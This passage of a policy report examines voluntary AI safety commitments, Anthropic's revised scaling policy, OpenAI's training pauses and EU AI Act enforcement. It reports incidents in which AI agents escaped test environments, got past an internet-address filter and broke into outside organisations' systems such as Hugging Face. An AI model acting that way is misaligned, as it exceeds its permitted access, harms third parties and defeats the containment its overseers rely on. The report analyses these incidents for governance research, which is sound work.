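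METR's later work weakens the first objection, since METR publicly challenged Anthropic's wording on a subject the company cared about. The other two objections still apply. Two and a half people can examine one question in eleven weeks, but they could not monitor everything a large developer has promised. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

It is also hard to tell what METR's findings changed. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted material, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for accelerated research. Four days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's assessment may have hastened that statement, but Anthropic already had the underlying data and had told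 investors before METR published that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

Accountability, as Rost uses the term, requires that outsiders can observe what a company does, that a competent body can make the company explain itself, and that this body can impose consequences. METR's access greatly improved observation, and its interviews helped somewhat with explanation. None of the methods gives outside checkers the power to penalise a company, or a right to demand information like the one the EU's AI Office has.

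| Method | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who can refuse access | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring public documents, as Wang and colleagues did | What companies choose to publish | Universities and research funders | No one for published documents, but a company can publish less | Bad publicity |
| Regular ratings, such as the AI Safety Index | Public evidence and answers to a survey | The rating organisation and its donors | A company can ignore the survey | A low grade that campaigners, investors and customers can use |
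| Staff disclosures | Whatever the employee saw | Mainly the employee, who may lose a job | The company can limit what staff know and may threaten legal action | Press coverage, and sometimes an official inquiry |
| Tests by a government institute | How a model behaves in tests, often before release | Taxpayers | The developer, where testing is voluntary | Advice to the developer and the government; the British institute cannot block a release |
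| Outside review with internal access, as METR did at Anthropic | Internal data, private reports and interviews with staff | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic, which can decline requests and redact what METR publishes | A critical public report; Anthropic decides whether to act on it |

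## When competition weakens a voluntary commitment

Outside checkers can publicise a broken promise but cannot punish it, so a company that finds a promise hard to keep weighs the bad publicity from breaking it against what it would lose by keeping it. Competition increases that loss, because a developer that holds back a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not. In February 2026, Anthropic cited this problem when it dropped its pledge to pause. Yet later that year OpenAI twice stopped work on its most capable models without any agreement that its rivals would do the same.

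### The price of keeping a promise

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when:

p × F + R > C + B

On the left, p is the chance that someone detects and punishes a breach, F is the fine, and R is the loss of reputation the company expects. On the right, C is the cost of the safeguard and B is the business the company loses to rivals while it puts the safeguard in place.

Suppose a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $50 billion has promised to finish certain safeguards before it releases a model, and the delay will cost it $200 million. A maximum fine of 3% of turnover, as under the EU's AI Act, would be $1.5 billion. Leaving reputation aside, and assuming that the authorities would impose the maximum, that fine deters a breach if the chance of being caught and punished is at least about 13% (200 ÷ 1,500). A $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of California's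 SB 53, would not deter a breach by itself even if punishment were certain, because it is only 0.5% of the cost of the delay.

A voluntary code carries no fine, so the expected financial loss from reputational damage has to offset the whole $200 million. If one breach in ten came to light, each one exposed would have to cost the company $2 billion, or 4% of its turnover. A scandal that drove away several large customers might cost that much, but publishing a safety report three weeks late almost certainly would not.

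The formula leaves out the harm that a safeguard prevents. If a model damages its developer's systems or a customer's, the developer bears some of the loss, so it has a reason to be careful even without a promise. But most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the developer, so self-interest gives it much less reason to guard against that risk. The formula also leaves out managers and staff who care about safety for its own sake.

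### When each company waits for the other

The business a company loses depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a model for extra testing. The tests cost $50 million, and each company values the lower risk of an accident at $100 million. If only one delays, it loses $150 million of business to the other. The company that releases gains that business but looks careless by comparison, which costs it $120 million. These are the results for one company, in millions of dollars:

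| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | +50 | −100 |
| Company releases | +30 | 0 |

Each company does best by copying the other. Both would rather delay together than release together, but neither wants to delay alone, because it would lose $100 million. Reliable information about the rival may be enough to make both delay. If nobody noticed who had skipped the tests, however, a company that released alone would gain the full $150 million, and each would release regardless of what the other did. Information about the rival would then make no difference, and the promise would hold only if something else, such as a fine, changed the payoffs.

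*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research, and other developers receive notice and pause related work. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. This would remove most of the advantage of going ahead, if each developer could check that the others had stopped.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

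For more than two years, Anthropic's safety framework appeared to commit the company to stop if it could not make a model safe enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic presented the framework as a public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

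Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge with two sets of measures. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4. The second contains its recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

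The rewrite moved the most expensive future safeguards into the second set. One is security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights. Another is a case that the risks from AI that automates research have been reduced to an acceptable level. The old policy required Anthropic to make this case once a model could do all the work of one of its junior researchers. The company now recommends that the industry make a similar case, at a higher threshold, but doesn't promise to make one itself.

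Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for global catastrophe. The second version went further, with a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic therefore used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, whereas under the new policy it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

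### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge was the two-company problem on a larger scale. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

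Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Explaining the change, the company wrote that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act, at a time when American politics favoured competitiveness over regulation.

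Some of the planned safeguards may have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had judged that the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise that level of security, but a weaker reason to drop the pledge to pause, because a company that cannot protect a dangerous model can still decline to train it.

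Williams and Freund also argue for the change on the grounds that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Later events are consistent with this argument. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had not drawn the same conclusion about its newest released model, although it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic may have found the declaration easier to make because it no longer obliged the company to stop. Securities law, which penalises companies for misleading investors, may have mattered at least as much.

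### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and reports on its progress. The goals are not binding, but the company has met at least one early. In February it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October, by its own assessment.

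Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

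Anthropic is automatically required to get outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and the company has removed information that readers would need to judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic went beyond that requirement with the August report, which METR reviewed even though Anthropic did not think its models had reached that level.

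Three clauses link Anthropic's conduct to that of its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as those rivals do | Yes, until it does |
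| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of the clauses commits Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation that led it to rewrite the policy. The second clause requires evidence about every leading competitor, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. If all developers adopted the same clause, each could wait for proof that the others were being careful, and none would have to go first.

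Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, includes a sentence added in April stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the clauses do not cover. Another revision that month let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic narrowed the group of staff entitled to fully unredacted reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It also committed to disclosing when it had redacted a public report.

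The July revision also clarified the threshold for accelerated research. If AI tools doubled the pace of research but other factors halved it, overall progress would be no faster than before, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. This fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it means that AI could be doing much of the research before the threshold applies.

In October Anthropic added a plan to address the speed of AI development as well as the release of dangerous models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to produce a policy framework by January 15, 2027.

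### Was Anthropic right to change it?

Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative". They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pledge, which had made such releases embarrassing. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act. They doubt that a risk report that admitted high risk but defended the release would have the same effect.

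They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, many of which followed Anthropic's. Some people had lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

They became more positive after closer study. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an open change of policy to a promise it would not keep. Keeping the pledge and then using its escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its own model added. They also valued the risk reports for covering internal models and explaining decisions to proceed, which no other frontier company did in a structured way.

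Anthropic has a good defence for dropping a promise it did not expect to keep, which is that doing so was honest, but this does not explain why the replacement contains so few firm promises. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending on the roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before the company releases models above a certain capability. Either would restrict the company far less than an open-ended pause, and competitors' behaviour would be a poor excuse for refusing.

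Others at Anthropic argued for flexibility. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred it to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that a leading company can make its rivals more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices.

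This mechanism would increase R in the formula, because a careless company would find it harder to hire. But Amodei accepts that it works best for a company at the front, and that being at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws rivals into two races, one towards safer practice and one towards more powerful AI. If even the safest practice is inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the gains from the first race do not justify the second. He also notes that Anthropic has sometimes, but not always, accepted short-term disadvantages to do the right thing.

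Williams and Freund's last criticism was that a company blaming a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

### OpenAI's clause and late safety reports

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI published a version of its framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

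OpenAI's policy is stricter than Anthropic's new one in one respect, because its requirements stay in place until a rival does something specific, while Anthropic withdrew its pledge in advance. But the test of overall risk gets easier to pass as rivals become less careful, since another dangerous model adds less risk when a similar one is already available. Being more careful than the least careful competitor could also be a very low standard.

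Companies have also fallen short on promises that are much easier to keep. Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House that they would report publicly on significant new models. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, the document describing its tests and limits, about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

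Competition may have encouraged the hurry, but neither case proves it. Each company called its model "experimental" or "not frontier", which arguably put it outside the promise. A vague promise makes this easy, and the company's reputation probably suffers little because only specialists notice a missing document.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain by competition. On 7 August 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing work and slowing its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development.

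OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for concern: the preliminary evidence about Astra, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

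OpenAI's second training pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. According to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

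OpenAI ended that training run. It then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, while it fixed the gap and retested the system. Its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe, had relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* records that the pause ended on 1 October.

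### Promises, incidents or legal exposure

The framework probably contributed to the August pause. OpenAI acted on evidence that Astra might have reached a published threshold, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. But OpenAI might have slowed down anyway, because its agents had just broken into another company's systems. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and before the news about Astra.

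The incident is a much better explanation for the September decision. OpenAI had already classified Astra as Critical three weeks earlier, so no new threshold prompted the decision. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that an agent then escaped despite the security upgrades made after the first incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already warned that companies might need to slow down, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*.

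Legal exposure may have reinforced both decisions. Under SB 53, OpenAI could no longer treat its framework as purely voluntary. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million would hardly matter to OpenAI, but lawsuits or investigations over break-ins could cost far more. Hours before the second pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers were also pressing developers to slow down, though President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". No public evidence shows that legal advice led to either pause, but companies rarely publish such advice.

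OpenAI also gave up less in the September pause than it might seem. The pause lasted less than two weeks, and according to the Beijing report, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running, so the company could still sell its existing products. Anthropic was holding back some work too. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and finding three escapes by its own models, it moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability and suspended non-essential training, according to the same report. OpenAI therefore stood to fall less far behind than if its closest rival had continued at full speed.

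In a November essay summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It proposes that all developers meet shared safety standards before exceeding agreed limits. OpenAI does not specify where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the safety check.

### Anthropic delays without a pledge

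In June 2026, Anthropic warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that five months later the company nonetheless postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model follows human intentions and values. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

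None of the three competitor clauses clearly required this delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called it proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. But Anthropic was under pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

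The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or to prevent a more expensive accident. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors valued Anthropic less for slowing down.

### When commitments held

Anthropic and OpenAI kept commitments, or held back without one, when doing so alone was manageable. Anthropic says it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and OpenAI's September pause was short and left its products on sale. But Anthropic withdrew its pledge when it expected future safeguards to be extremely expensive or impossible without help. A code that asks for a series of short, clearly defined delays may therefore achieve more than one that asks for an open-ended halt.

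Voluntary restraint also held up better when the danger threatened the developer. An agent that escapes from OpenAI's network can embarrass the company within days and expose it to lawsuits. The risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon is harder to measure, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Voluntary restraint is therefore likely to be weakest for severe risks that have not yet caused an incident, the risks the Seoul commitments were written to address.

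Developers did not always keep even inexpensive commitments when the wording was loose and few people were watching, as the late and missing model reports show. For expensive safeguards, rivals' behaviour mattered more, and both companies now want governments to help. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers alongside government measures that "shift incentives".

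Anthropic's latest proposal gives a rough idea of how much difference binding every developer might make. Amodei suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. It calls this shorter wait an experiment and could extend it, but 14 days is the most it has agreed to so far while its rivals remain free to continue.

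## Binding rules in the European Union and South Korea

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a careful developer needs its rivals to accept the same limits. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting such common limits than any voluntary code, because it applies to every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer cannot excuse a breach by pointing to a careless rival. But the AI Office could not fine developers until August 2026, a year after their duties began. By early December it had sent formal questions to several developers and was reportedly preparing to investigate two of them.

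### What developers must do

Under the Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is the company that puts it on the EU market, usually the developer. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider has four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

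Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. The developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware that holds it. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control.

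Like SB 53, the Act doesn't define how much risk is too much, but the AI Office can decide that a developer's safeguards are inadequate and require better ones.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers of models that reached the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's briefing service. A company may therefore lawfully sell an older model without a training summary while the Act requires one for its newer model.

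### An optional code for a compulsory law

The Act states its duties broadly, so the Commission had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with more specific steps. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers may choose whether to sign it, but they must obey the Act either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those that don't sign "need to demonstrate compliance through other means".

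The safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, and much of it resembles the Seoul commitments. A signatory writes a safety framework, defines risk levels, tests each model against them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model that explains the decision. After a serious incident, the signatory has between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days.

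These steps make the Act more precise without making the code law. Under the code, a developer explains its reasoning to a regulator that can ask for commercially sensitive details, whereas the Seoul commitments let it leave those details out of what it tells the public.

The main benefit of signing the code is easier supervision. The Commission promises signatories more trust, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing does not give a company immunity if it breaches the Act.

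A company that refuses to sign therefore mostly faces extra legal and technical work. One with a large compliance department may accept that work so it can choose its own methods. The Act sets no penalty for refusing, but companies know that the regulator will treat them differently if they don't sign. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which overstates the pressure on them.

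### Who signed

The first list of signatories had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Cohere, and listed xAI as a partial signatory. Many of the others are small firms that are unlikely to train models with systemic risk.

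Meta refused to sign any part of the code. TechInformed reports that the company called it too restrictive and thought it set Europe "down the wrong path". Meta also argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. If the code does go further, a company that follows only the Act should spend less on compliance, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own reading of the Act is right.

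xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It accepted that this part promotes safety but described other requirements as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Its choice suggests that disclosure and copyright bothered it more than safety testing, which it had already promised at Seoul.

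No Chinese developer was on the 2025 list, but the Act still applies to those that offer their models in the EU. This is the largest practical difference from the Hiroshima reports, where a company that does not take part does not have to answer any questions.

The list of signatories is a poor guide to what the code changed, because most of the large ones already had safety frameworks when it appeared. Mistral is a better test, because it still had no published framework in December 2025. If any of its models has systemic risk, the code requires Mistral to write a framework, and the EU rules would be the most likely reason it did so. But Mistral would send the framework to the AI Office, so the public might never learn whether it wrote one.

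### A year of duties without fines

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had legal duties but faced no fines under the Act. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes this supervision as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so this is the view from their side.

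Cooperation did not get every company to comply. Many developers published only brief summaries of their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Publishing a summary is one of the Act's simplest duties, and anyone can check whether a company has done it. For at least some developers, a legal obligation without a penalty may have worked much like a voluntary code.

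That conclusion is less certain because older models were given extra time, so some companies without a summary may not have needed one yet. Still, the training summaries allow an unusually clean comparison, because the penalty changed in August 2026 while the duty stayed the same. If a company ignored the duty for a year and then published its summary soon after a formal request, the threat of enforcement would explain this better than the duty itself.

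### From a conversation to a fine

The Commission has said that it still prefers to start with dialogue. In one of its answers to companies, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects to hold more of them. If a dialogue doesn't settle the matter, the AI Office can go further:

| Step | What the AI Office can do | If the company resists |
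|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Ask technical questions informally | A formal request |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documentation, reports on models and details of training data | A further request, then a possible fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to source code if needed | A possible fine |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require the company to comply, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A possible fine |
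| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company can challenge the fine in the EU's court |

The percentage gives the higher maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, the fixed sum would allow a fine of up to 30% of turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

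The 3% limit in Article 101 also applies to companies that withhold information or refuse access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these breaches, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. Under the lower maximum, a company with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to refuse an evaluation than to fail one.

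A case can also end without a fine. If a company under investigation offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle this way. The procedure would let the Commission enforce a promise the company wrote itself, which no voluntary code can do.

Independent scientists can also start the process. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the Act's 60-member Scientific Panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model. An alert allows the office to request information, evaluate the model or require measures. The office has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. An employee who doubts a company's account of its testing can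 therefore report it to the office instead of the press.

The AI Office can require access to models that the Act covers, and refusing is itself a breach. This addresses the main complaint about voluntary checks, that the company decides what the checker sees.

### Thirty-five people

It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI put the number working on enforcement at about 35. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

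METR's review of a single question at Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks. At that rate, 35 officials could run 14 such reviews at once if they did nothing else. That would be enough to look closely at the handful of companies with the most capable models, as Touzet recommends, but not to verify what every developer tells the office. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Pour Demain and others say that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them, for example on computing power and test results.

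Politics may limit enforcement as much as staffing does. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the developers the AI Office would want to examine first are also American.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Each was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler thought the contents were more complicated than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties.

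Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety questions had not gone to every developer because the office had already been in close contact with some of them. The office asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including those that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal enquiries.

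These questions overlap heavily with those in the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire, which also covers protection of weights, outside testing and monitoring. If a company answers poorly, the OECD publishes the answer, whereas the AI Office can reply that it is incomplete, ask again, and eventually fine the company. However, the public doesn't see the answers given to the AI Office.

### Agents that reached other organisations

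Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. During tests, its Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, which Anthropic had not intended.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. Unlike the outside groups that rate companies, the office had a legal right to demand the missing information.

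Accounts differ on when the two companies received these requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in an October interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received them, and links this to the earlier round. Other reports date them to October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the August questions already covered containment, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

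In November, the Commission went on to ask both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

The European Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so neither company has been found to have broken the law.

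The requests do not explain everything the two companies changed after the incidents. Before the reported October requests, OpenAI had paused work in August and again in September, and Anthropic had moved engineers to safety work. However, the Act's duties were already in force and may have been one reason among several for these changes. The companies' answers to the November questions could help separate the causes, but they are confidential.

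### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer has put into service.

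A Commission official told Euronews that the office will not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison gives a reason to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't show that this law does so. The exemption depends on whether the developer had placed the model on the market, and a developer whose model escapes isn't offering it to anybody. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials that gather data on a system outside the laboratory, so it fits an accident badly.

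The duties themselves give the Commission a better argument. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models as well as their release and use. The duty to notify the Commission also begins while a model is in development. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is close to this argument.

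Scannell's side could respond that the exemption for work before release applies to the whole Act, so a duty in Article 55 cannot override it. The outcome may also depend on facts that the AI Office is still collecting. The exemption would not cover an escaped model that was already on sale in the EU, but the Commission's case would be considerably weaker if every model involved was unreleased.

Euractiv reported in the summer that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the Act. This is only weak evidence that the Act required a report. OpenAI may have believed that it had to notify the EU, or it may have done so as a precaution to keep good relations with its regulator.

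The dispute matters beyond these two cases because developers often test and use their most capable models internally for months before release. If Scannell is right, the EU's rules are weakest during that period. SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Acting on headlines

The first cases to test the Act came from widely reported incidents, despite warnings against letting publicity guide enforcement. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews (2026) in August that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights and risks to society. Touzet similarly worried that regulators might neglect biological risks because no visible warning had occurred. The copyright requests to more than 30 firms show that the AI Office has looked beyond cyber incidents.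 But a public break-in gives it evidence and political support that it would lack for a biological risk that has not yet caused a visible incident.

A fine is unlikely soon. Christoph's closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, a few months after the duties on the largest platforms began. It did not fine the company until December 2025. On the same timetable, a case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029, after developers had released several more generations of models.

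Proceedings can change conduct before they end, and Christoph argues that platforms took the earlier law more seriously once the Commission began to use it. The office can also require developers to add safeguards or withdraw a model without first imposing a fine. For a fast-moving developer, losing the EU market for a few months might be a stronger threat than a fine years later.

### The law that moved its own deadline

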